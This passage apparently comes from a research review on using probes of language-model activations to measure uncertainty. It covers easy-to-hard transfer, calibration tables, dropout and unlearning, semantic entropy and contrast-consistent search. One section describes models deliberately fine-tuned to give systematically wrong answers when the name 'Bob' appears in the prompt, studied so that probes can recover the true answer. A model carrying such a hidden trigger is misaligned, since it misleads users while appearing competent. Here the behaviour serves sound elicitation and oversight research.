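Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether easy labelled questions can replace hard ones as training data, since hard ones cost more and have less reliable labels. They divided four sets of questions into easy and hard, including science questions for grades 3 to 8 and a mixture of high-school and college questions. Six of their seven difficulty measures were human, such as school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly a group of smaller models predicted the right answer.

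They then compared a model's accuracy on the hard questions after it had seen no examples, easy examples or hard examples. Their main statistic is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones also provide:

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

For example, if a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples provide 80% of the improvement that hard ones do. With Llama-2-70b, a large open model from 2023, this share was between 70% and 100% in all six main comparisons. Some of these estimates are very imprecise because even hard examples raised accuracy only a little. For the college questions, the share was 97%, plus or minus 59 percentage points.

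These figures come from in-context learning, where the prompt includes a few labelled examples. Hase and colleagues also trained linear probes on up to 320 questions. They name in-context learning and fine-tuning as the most effective methods, which implies that the probes did less well, but the probe results show the same pattern. When hard labels were assumed to cost twice as much as easy ones, spending a fixed budget on easy labels more often than not gave better accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard labels. Easy labels also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

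The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, the share recovered was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

This is good evidence about answering hard questions, but we can learn little from it about uncertainty. The probe chose the answer option with the highest total, w·h, so its accuracy did not depend on the scale of these totals.

The easy questions were easy for people, but not necessarily for the model. Llama-2-70b answered about 57% of the high-school and college questions together correctly. Even if it did no better than guessing on the college questions, it would still have got about a quarter of the high-school questions wrong. The probes were therefore trained on many questions that the model was probably unsure about, which known-statement selection would have removed.

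### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe can find the right answer to a hard question when the model's output is wrong. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 12 tasks. Each fine-tuned model answered correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, but made a systematic mistake if it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for instance, the mistake was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high.

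Each task had its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or how few people lived in a city. The easiest quarter of examples counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easy examples and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

The best kind of probe, which used two activations per example, one for each possible answer, reached an average AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's mistaken labels scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard examples, so the best kind of probe recovered about 75% of the gap between them. An ordinary logistic-regression probe recovered 68% and a mean-difference probe 69%. Results varied by task, and the best kind of probe recovered 92% of the gap for questions about which hemisphere a city is in but only 40% for a set of science questions.

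Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output.

These results are strong evidence that easy examples can reveal a direction that still separates true from false on harder ones. However, the fine-tuning had taught each model its task using correct labels, so even the hard examples were of a familiar kind. Neither this study nor that of Hase and colleagues tested the scale of the scores.

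### Later checks

Later studies have mixed results. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated each question's difficulty from how thousands of language models had done on it, using a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer is sigmoid(ability − difficulty). They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others.

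Kordi and colleagues found that training on one difficulty level helped mainly on neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the original model. They also found that human ratings of difficulty barely correlate with what models find difficult, so many of the hard questions in earlier studies may have been easy for a model.

This weakens the general argument for training on easy data, but it matters less for probes. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's parameters, which can damage abilities the model already has, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

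Probes can sometimes rank examples that look nothing like their training data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B version.

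Some evidence about calibration is also favourable. Bao and colleagues trained truth probes on simple statements and applied them to answers to exam and trivia questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. They report that the scores were calibrated on certain tasks, and they used the scores to filter out unreliable answers. The scale can therefore transfer in some cases, but a probe's training settings can also produce roughly the right scale by luck.

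### A direct test of the scores

Hager and colleagues tested the problem directly, using probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They trained the probes on the 1,000 multiple-choice questions about science and common sense that had passed their smaller-model filter. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Each model still got some of the questions wrong, so the training data for the baseline probes included a few wrong answers.

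The researchers trained one linear probe on the activation just after the question and another on the activation after the model's answer. They tested both on GPQA, on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of a standard exam benchmark), and on ARC-Easy (grade-school science questions). The table shows the range across the three models for the baseline probes trained on the activation after the answer.

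| Test set | Model's accuracy | Probe's calibration error | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93–98% | 0.01–0.05 | 0.77–0.84 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37–68% | 0.26–0.46 | 0.68–0.74 |
| GPQA | 25–55% | 0.40–0.61 | 0.49–0.69 |

A probe that gave every answer a score of 0.95, roughly how often the models were right in training, would have a calibration error of 0.40 on a test set where a model is right 55% of the time. On the two hard sets, the errors of the Phi-4 and Gemma probes are all within 0.02 of what this constant score would give on the same set. The Llama probe did somewhat better, with errors 0.13 to 0.15 lower.

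The probes that read the activation before the answer were worse at ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.53 on the hard sets. The example at the start of this section comes from one of these probes. Llama answered 25% of the GPQA questions correctly, and the probe's calibration error was 0.73, which is possible only if nearly all its scores were very high.

### Making a model less sure on purpose

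Hager and colleagues then tried to create the missing examples of uncertainty without collecting hard questions. They damaged the model slightly so that it became unsure about easy questions whose answers are known. They trained the probe on the damaged model's activations and mistakes, then used it on the original model. This can work only if the two models' activations are similar enough for the same probe to work on both.

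One kind of damage is dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers inside a network to zero. Researchers normally use it during training to stop a network from relying too much on any one part. Hager and colleagues applied it in the attention layers at rates of 10% to 16% while collecting the data for the probe.

They also tried adding the noise in the small neural networks that follow attention in each layer. With the Llama probes, this worked less well in three of four comparisons by calibration error and in all four by Brier score. They suggest that noise added earlier passes through more of the model's normal processing, so its effects look more like real uncertainty.

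The other kind is unlearning by gradient ascent, which is gradient descent in reverse. Each step raises the model's loss on the right answers:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss

The researchers made the model unlearn 11,679 science questions, using small steps and stopping early so that the model changed only a little. They did not make it unlearn the common-sense questions, so that the probe also had examples where the model was still sure.

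Whether damaging the model improves the probe's calibration depends on the method. In a trial with a smaller Llama model, gradient ascent on all the weights reduced the probe's calibration error from 0.23 to 0.08, but a method that limits how far the model moves from the original raised it to 0.27.

Too little damage would leave the model highly confident about everything, and too much would make its activations unlike the original model's. Choosing the amount of damage would normally require hard labelled questions. Hager and colleagues instead chose the settings that produced the most varied probe scores on easy questions. If a probe scores everything near 1, the variance of its scores is close to 0, so higher variance suggests that the probe has learned to distinguish degrees of confidence. For Llama, they show that probes with more varied scores on easy questions also tended to do better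 on a separate set of GPQA questions.

This rule is a reasonable guide, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. A probe that scored half the questions 0 and the other half 1 would have the highest possible variance, but its scores would indicate no uncertainty about any question. The rule probably works only over a limited range of settings. The researchers considered dropout rates from 2% to 20%.

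### What changed, and what it cost

The next table averages the published results over the three models and both probe positions. For each method, the hard columns average 12 results from GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and the easy columns average six from ARC-Easy. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the probe's score and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

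| Probe's training data | Hard: calibration error | Hard: Brier score | Hard: AUROC | Easy: calibration error | Easy: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Model after unlearning | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Model with dropout | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Dropout and unlearning greatly improved calibration on hard questions but hardly changed discrimination. Dropout lowered the Brier score in 11 of 12 cases, and unlearning lowered it in 10. The largest gains were with Llama. On MMLU-Pro, dropout reduced the calibration error of the probe that reads the activation after the answer from 0.46 to 0.10, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71. For Gemma on GPQA, the calibration error remained above 0.5 at both positions with dropout.

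The improved scores are still poor. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 yields a Brier score of 0.25. The dropout probes beat this in four of the 12 cases, the unlearning probes in two, and the baseline probes in one. So the damaged models mostly produced probes that were less misleading than the baseline probes, but still worse than scoring every answer 0.5.

Training with artificial uncertainty can make a probe worse on easy questions, depending on the method. Hager and colleagues' observation that such a probe matches or beats the baseline in every ARC-Easy setting holds only if one picks the better of the two methods each time. Dropout alone gave a worse Brier score than the baseline in five of six cases. With Phi-4, which answered 98% of these questions correctly, one dropout probe had a calibration error of 0.27. If that probe was consistently underconfident, its scores averaged about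 0.71.

Unlearning did better, matching or improving on the baseline's Brier score in five of six cases. (The two Phi-4 results for unlearning are identical on every measure, which may be a copying error.) Someone who expects mostly easy questions therefore has reason to prefer unlearning, even though it takes more computation and helps less on hard ones.

### Ranking can transfer without the scale

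Only Hager and colleagues measured the scale of the scores, so their results don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues or Mallen and colleagues. Together, the three studies' results are roughly what we would expect if easy examples determine a probe's direction but not its scale.

The MMLU-Pro results fit this explanation well. The baseline probes that read the activation after the answer had AUROCs of about 0.7, so their scores helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But for Phi-4 and Gemma, the probes were about as badly calibrated as if they had given every answer a score of 0.95.

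The GPQA results fit less well because the ranking also deteriorated there. The same three probes had AUROCs of 0.69, 0.59 and 0.49. The test had only 198 questions, so chance alone would typically move an AUROC by 0.04 or 0.05, but the average is still clearly lower than on MMLU-Pro.

Some of this decline could come from the change of dataset rather than from difficulty. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven question sets and tested each probe on the other sets. Performance dropped clearly when the dataset changed, especially when the question format changed too. But ARC-Easy was also a new dataset for the probes of Hager and colleagues, and they remained well calibrated and ranked answers fairly well on it, so difficulty more likely explains most of the overconfidence.

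The comparison between these studies is also weakened by a difference in what their probes were trained to predict. Hase and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues trained probes to identify true answers, while Hager and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the model had answered correctly. A truth direction might transfer to hard questions more easily than a direction for the model's own mistakes, because a training set that the model answers almost perfectly still contains plenty of false statements but very few mistakes. None of the three studies tested whether a truth probe trained only on statements the model knows is calibrated.

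Where a probe still ranks answers well on hard questions, labelling a few of those questions may be enough to fix the worst errors. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) describes a system that answers a question only if a confidence score passes a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate below a target. When the threshold was set on an easier dataset, two small models had error rates several times the target on a harder one. Resetting the threshold with 25 labelled questions from the harder dataset brought errors back under control, although the models then answered fewer questions. This system doesn't use a probe, and choosing one threshold is easier than calibrating a range of scores.

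Other failures are unrelated to scale. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims that have no settled answer, such as typically liberal or conservative views. A good method would give the mathematics solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in the middle. The researchers measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from the mathematics solutions. A share of 50% means that the scores for both kinds of statement are equally spread out.

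Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but the share was below 60% for every method that used no labels from the test material. At 60%, the mathematics scores are only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones. Recalibrating the slope can't raise the share, because multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves it unchanged.

### Does artificial uncertainty resemble the real kind?

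Hager and colleagues take the better calibration on hard questions as evidence that artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty, and their results partly support this. The Llama results rule out the alternative that damaging the model just teaches the probe to give lower scores to everything. Calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between the average score and the model's accuracy, so the scores the dropout probe gave after the answer must have averaged at least 0.73 on ARC-Easy and at most 0.43 on GPQA. The probe therefore responded to some difference between the two sets.

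The unlearning probes could have learned a different shortcut, which was to give low scores to all science questions. Their training set combined science questions, which the model had partly unlearned, with common-sense questions, which it hadn't. This shortcut would have improved calibration on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. But it would also have led to low scores on the science questions in ARC-Easy, where the unlearning probes mostly remained well calibrated.

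The AUROC results are less encouraging. On average, the probe didn't get better at telling the original model's right answers from its wrong ones, though one might expect it to if a damaged model's uncertainty closely resembled real uncertainty. Hager and colleagues compare the benefit to recalibration without the usual calibration data.

There is also no strong reason to expect a close match. Dropout adds noise to a model that still contains the answer, whereas a model facing a hard question may never have learned the answer. Gradient ascent makes the right answer less likely, but the model could become confident in a wrong answer rather than unsure.

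To see whether the kind of uncertainty matters, Hager and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a question is ambiguous, since ambiguity is a source of aleatoric uncertainty. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have labelled each question as ambiguous or not.

The resulting probes improved on the baseline's Brier score in eight of 12 cases, compared with 11 for dropout. Their average AUROC on the hard sets was 0.55, below the baseline's 0.59. The drop was larger for the probes that read the activation after the answer, from 0.65 to 0.55. Hager and colleagues conclude that recognising ambiguous questions and recognising answers the model is unsure about are too different to substitute for each other.

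However, the experiment doesn't isolate the type of uncertainty. The ambiguity probes were trained on different questions and labels from the other probes, and their labels didn't indicate whether the model's answers were right. Training both kinds of probe to predict the model's mistakes, on questions of similar style and topic, would give a closer comparison.

The ambiguity probes are perhaps more useful as a check on the main result. Their average calibration error on the hard sets was 0.33, compared with 0.45 for the baseline and 0.31 for unlearning, even though they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma on GPQA, the ambiguity probe applied before the answer had an error of 0.13, compared with 0.59 for dropout. A probe can therefore greatly improve calibration just by giving lower scores to hard-looking questions, even if it has not learned to recognise the model's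 uncertainty.

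## What can a probe be trained on instead of truth labels?

Researchers have trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer is right, to predict how much its repeated answers disagree, and to return scores that obey the laws of probability. Probes trained to predict whether an answer is right have produced well-calibrated scores on factual questions, but they need an answer key. The other two kinds don't, so researchers can train them on questions that make the model unsure, including ones nobody can answer. But none of these targets is the model's credence. The best-known method based on the laws of probability also pushes every score towards 0 or 1.

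### Whether the model's answers are right

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of the reply "True" as a confidence score. They also trained each model to predict, from a question alone, whether the model would answer it correctly. The labels for this training came from several sampled answers per question. If a model is right in seven of ten attempts, for instance, the label can be 0.7 rather than the 0 or 1 of a truth label.

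Many later researchers left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe, as Hager and colleagues did. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 TriviaQA questions to two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Another model marked the answers against the key. The probe read the activation between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. Xi and colleagues compared the probe's scores with the confidence that the reasoning model stated as a number from 1 to 100. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and on three sets of factual questions not used to train the probe.

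| Test questions | Answers right | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.95 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.91 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.71 |

The EntityQuestions result is surprising because Hager and colleagues' baseline probes were badly overconfident on hard questions. The training data most likely explains the difference. Hager and colleagues' filter left few mistakes to learn from, whereas Xi and colleagues didn't filter TriviaQA. If Qwen did about as well on the training questions as on the test questions, the probe learned from roughly 2,700 mistakes, which provide the information about scale that known-statement selection removes. The studies also used different models and question formats, so this isn't a controlled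 comparison.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that probes had a similar advantage over stated confidence in five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. After the model had answered, the best probe's calibration error was lower by 0.17 on factual recall and 0.18 on logical reasoning, but by only 0.06 on mathematics. Kale took the training and test questions from the same datasets and kept both right and wrong answers to at most 65% of each set. The results therefore give little evidence about how probes perform on new kinds of question, or on sets where the model is nearly always right.

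The Qwen probe was also poorly calibrated on mathematics. Xi and colleagues trained it only on TriviaQA and applied it to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.64 for stated confidence, but its calibration error was 0.40. The model was right 94% of the time, so if the probe's scores were too low throughout, they averaged about 0.55. Giving every answer a score of 0.94 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with the probe's 0.24.

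The probe's ranking transferred to mathematics without its scale, much as in the experiments on easy and hard questions, except that this probe was underconfident. A change in the model's accuracy can't fully explain this, because the probe stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions, where accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, so the kind of question seems to matter too.

### Success is not belief

A probe can predict success well without distinguishing between the answers to a single question. To test this, Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and looked at questions that had both right and wrong answers. Within these questions, the Qwen probe's AUROC was 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.65 over all four datasets. Most of its overall AUROC therefore came from separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate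 as choosing the most common answer.

This is a problem for anyone who wants the model's credence in a particular statement. In one example from the paper, Qwen was asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York with a stated confidence of 85, and the probe scored that answer 0.665. The correct answer is Glasgow. If 0.665 were the model's credence in York, its credence in Glasgow could be at most 0.335. But a probe that responds mainly to the question might give "Glasgow" about the same score as "York", and the two scores would then add up to more than 1.

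Xi and colleagues found this kind of excess in stated confidence. When they asked the original Qwen model about mutually exclusive answers to the same question, its confidences added up to 2.29 on average. They then replaced the confidence numbers in the model's written reasoning with probe scores and fine-tuned a base version of the model on the edited text. This lowered the average total to 1.38, which is still above 1, the maximum for coherent credences. The fine-tuned model's calibration error on the three unfamiliar datasets averaged 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the original.

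The same experiment compared the probe's scores with a more obvious training label, the share of sampled answers that were right. With ten samples, this share was the better estimate of how often the model would answer a question correctly. Its typical error was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the average probe score. But on the unfamiliar datasets, a model fine-tuned to state this share had a calibration error of 0.23, twice that of a model fine-tuned to state the probe's scores.

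Xi and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model can learn to reproduce the probe's scores because they contain only information that the model's activations already encode. The share of right answers also reflects differences that the activations don't encode, and the model can only memorise these question by question. They say their experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, the most accurate label is not always the best one to train on.

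The probe misses some mistakes. Xi and colleagues trained another probe on multiple-choice questions and asked the model each test question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

The score of 0.67 is far too high as a prediction of success, because all these answers are wrong, but it may understate how strongly the model believes them. A model that keeps choosing the same answer wherever it appears in the list may well believe it, in which case its credence would be close to 1. Training on correctness moves the score away from that credence and towards how often such answers are right.

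### How much the model's answers disagree

Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, so researchers can compute it without knowing which answer is right. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict it from a single activation.

To calculate semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Another language model then grouped the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. "Glasgow" and "It was Glasgow" would count as one answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

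H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose that six of the ten answers to the City of Culture question are Glasgow, three are York and one is Edinburgh. With natural logarithms, the three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so H is 0.90.

| How the ten answers divide | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
| Five and five | 0.69 |
| Six, three and one | 0.90 |
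| All ten differ | 2.30 |

H would still be 0.90 if the counts were swapped, with six answers for York and three for Glasgow. It measures the model's uncertainty about the question as a whole, not its credence in any one answer.

Kossen and colleagues then labelled each entropy "high" or "low". They chose the threshold that makes each group as uniform as possible, by minimising the squared distances between the entropies and their group's average. If six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.3, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 1.5. They reported that this method worked well compared with alternatives such as training on graded labels.

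The two labels discard much of the information about how uncertain the model is, since 1.5 and 2.3 both count as high. They also change the meaning of the probe's output. A score of 0.9 means that the model's answers to this question would probably vary a lot, not that its answer has a 10% chance of being right or that its credence in that answer is 0.1.

### Do semantic entropy probes transfer better?

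The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high, with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well when given an activation from before the model began to answer.

One experiment suggests that these probes detect more than the style of a question. Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. This raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although its training data included no questions with such passages.

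The main comparison tested how well semantic entropy probes and probes trained on whether the model's answers were right could predict errors. They did about equally well on test questions from the datasets used in training. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probes had higher AUROCs for every model tested. The advantage ranged from 2.2 points (hundredths of AUROC) for Llama-2-70B writing full sentences to 10.5 for Mistral-7B writing short answers. Sampling ten answers and calculating the entropy directly still worked better than the semantic entropy probe, but it takes about ten times as much computation for each new question.

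Kossen and colleagues give two possible explanations for the better transfer. Entropy depends only on the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it, so entropy may be easier to read from activations. Alternatively, a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics in the training data the model is good at, which is of little use on other data.

Entropy labels can also produce shortcuts. Of the four datasets, only BioASQ, a biomedical one, had many yes-or-no questions. These usually have low entropy because only two answers are possible, and with two groups H can't exceed 0.69. Kossen and colleagues think that a probe can score highly on BioASQ with Llama-2-7B just by recognising yes-or-no questions. The same limit is also a problem for truth probes, since a model asked whether a statement is true has only two possible answers.

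Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, retested semantic entropy probes alongside a different kind of label. They group a model's sampled answers by meaning, then show the model a multiple-choice question whose options are one answer from each group and "None of the above". The label is the probability that the model assigns to the answer being assessed. If the model assigns Glasgow 0.6, the probe's training target for that answer is 0.6, not rounded to 0 or 1.

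When probes trained on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-32B were tested on Natural Questions, the probe with graded labels had a substantially better Brier score than both the semantic entropy probe and a probe trained on correctness. On new TriviaQA questions, it was about as good as the correctness probe. This is encouraging for measuring credences, because each graded label applies to one answer and preserves intermediate values. But the labels come from the model's output when it is asked to choose, so a probe trained on them can't show whether the model's internal state differs from its output.

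The study's results also give reason to doubt semantic entropy itself. On TriviaQA, with eight extra samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 across seven models, while the probability of the model's answer, which needs no extra samples, reached 0.88 to 0.90. On Natural Questions, with four extra samples, semantic entropy did slightly better than answer probability for the five Qwen models and worse for the two Gemma models. However, the sampling temperature was only 0.5, which could hide some of the models' uncertainty.

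Xi and colleagues tried a related label, the share of sampled answers that agree with the one being scored. Fine-tuning Qwen to state this share led to a calibration error of 0.24 on the unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.11 for the correctness probe's scores. On the 13% of questions where agreement was far below the probe's score, agreement underestimated the model's accuracy by 0.38.

Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical right ones. This is a serious weakness in an error detector but a smaller one in a measure of belief, since the model may be confident in its mistake. A model could also be confident in ten different answers if it were asked to name any European City of Culture, because the question has many right answers. High entropy indicates a gap in the model's knowledge only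 if the question has one right answer and a clear meaning.

### A statement and its negation

Another way to train a probe without labels is to use the laws of probability. A person with a credence of 0.7 that cats are mammals should have a credence of 0.3 that they are not. Burns, Ye and colleagues used this rule to build a method called contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

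The method starts with contrast pairs, such as a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". One member of each pair must be true, but nobody has to say which. The two groups of activations differ in an obvious way, since one group ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract each group's mean from its activations and divide by its standard deviation, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains. A probe then gives the two members of a pair scores of q⁺ and q⁻, and training minimises

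(q⁺ + q⁻ − 1)² + min(q⁺, q⁻)²

The first term measures how far the two scores are from adding up to 1. With this term alone, a probe could reach a perfect loss by giving everything a score of 0.5. The second term penalises the lower of the two scores, so intermediate scores increase the loss.

| q⁺ | q⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
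| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If the model's credence in a statement is 0.6, a probe that reports 0.6 has a loss of 0.16, but reporting 0.99 would cut the loss to 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore argue that these probes can at best identify what a model believes outright, not its probabilities. A loss that makes honest probabilities the best choice, such as cross-entropy, depends on whether each statement is true, so it requires labels.

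The consistency term can't correct the scale either. Suppose again that a probe reads the model's log-odds, which are z for a statement and −z for its negation. For any slope a, sigmoid(a·z) and sigmoid(−a·z) add up to 1. Probes with slopes of 0.3 and 3 are therefore equally consistent, and the confidence term always favours the steeper one. Training on filtered truth labels also makes the slope steeper, but the confidence term does so even when the model is unsure about many of the training statements.

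The consistency term may not contribute much to finding the direction. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with a simpler method that subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, finds the line along which these differences vary most, and classifies each pair by which side of zero it falls on. They suggest that the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning account for much of the search's success. If so, a probe's success on contrast pairs is weak evidence that the model has coherent credences.

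### Adding an "uncertain" class

*Does It Know?* describes a variant of contrast-consistent search that sorts statements into true, false and uncertain, again without labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also use a third class, but they train it on labelled examples. In *Does It Know?*, discarding the statements classed as uncertain improved accuracy on the rest across a range of models and tasks. This suggests that the probe is more likely to be wrong about the statements in that class. But the class doesn't provide a credence, since statements with credences of 40% and 60% could both count as uncertain.

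To test this variant, the researchers collected true and falsified facts with dates from several years of news articles. Anyone who knows when a model's training data ends can easily collect statements outside the model's knowledge by selecting events that happened later. The model isn't necessarily uncertain about these statements, because it can be confident that a scheduled election took place or that a leading team won.

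In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal examine whether a probe's readings of harmful and safe statements stay consistent when the statements are reversed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) examines when probe scores behave like conditional probabilities, so that a claim's score depends in the right way on a preceding premise.

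### Many related statements

A statement and its negation are the smallest set of statements that the laws of probability constrain. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) extends the idea to any number of related events. For example, the probabilities of warm, rainy weather and cold, rainy weather must add up to the probability of rain.

They measure incoherence as the distance from a set of scores to the nearest coherent set. Suppose a probe gives rain 0.5, warm rain 0.3 and cold rain 0.4. The scores for warm and cold rain should add up to 0.5, but they add up to 0.7. If distance means the sum of squared differences, the nearest coherent scores are 0.57 for rain, 0.23 for warm rain and 0.33 for cold rain. For a single statement and its negation, this distance is proportional to the consistency term in contrast-consistent search.

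Larger sets of events could help determine the probe's scale. Suppose a model's credences that the 1990 City of Culture was Glasgow, York or Edinburgh are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and that a probe reads the model's log-odds correctly except for an unknown slope.

| Slope | Glasgow | York | Edinburgh | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

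In this example, only the right slope makes the scores add up to 1, so coherence can identify the slope, which neither filtered labels nor contrast pairs could do. The constraint is weaker when one credence is above 0.5, because a very steep slope then sends that score to 1 and the others to 0, and these also add up to 1.

The method also assumes that the model's own credences are coherent. The stated confidences that Xi and colleagues measured were far from coherent, and internal credences may be no better. If they aren't, training a probe to be coherent moves its scores away from what the model believes and towards what a more consistent model would believe. To allow for this, Hess and Levine propose training several probes on different layers and phrasings. They suggest that if the scores remain far from coherent, the model may have no beliefs about the events, or the probes may have failed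 to find them. However, if all the probes give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, that counts as a coherent belief.

Adding more events doesn't automatically remove the pressure towards certainty. Hess and Levine still include a term that rewards decisive scores, and they discuss several ways to define it. They also consider dropping it and measuring incoherence with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Suppose the probe aims for a score of p, but random noise with variance S² affects its log-odds. For a statement and its negation, the expected incoherence is then about

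S² × p(1 − p)/2

This is 0.125 S² at p = 0.5 and 0.005 S² at p = 0.99. The two differ because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so the same noise moves a score of 0.5 much further than one of 0.99. Hess and Levine see this as a possible advantage, because it might make the separate term unnecessary. It is a drawback for measuring uncertainty, since the probe can reduce its loss by giving more extreme scores than the model.

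### Coherence without belief

Even a perfectly coherent set of scores may measure something other than the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a probe that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. The probability that a statement is both, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, equals 1, so a probe could satisfy the rule for contrast pairs by tracking popularity along with truth.

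Requiring scores to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some of these alternatives, but not all, because any coherent person's credences would also pass. If a model represents what a typical encyclopedia editor would think, a probe could recover the editor's credences instead of the model's own, including sensible intermediate values, and no coherence test would reveal the mistake.

Levinstein and Herrmann also found a simpler failure when they trained contrast-consistent probes on LLaMA 30B, using scientific facts, statements about companies, and the negations of both. Linear probes reached losses of only 0.002 to 0.004, so their scores were consistent and confident, but their accuracy was 53–56%, barely better than guessing. Small neural-network probes did no better. In two of the three layers tested, they had learned to detect which sentence in each pair contained the negation,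 even though the means and standard deviations had been adjusted to hide this.

### Recovering the chances of dice

Testing whether coherence helps with intermediate probabilities requires events with known probabilities. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used dice rolls in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*. They wrote 1,728 training questions, such as "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?", each paired with a question about the opposite event. They wrote another 480 questions for testing, with different numbers of rolls and sides.

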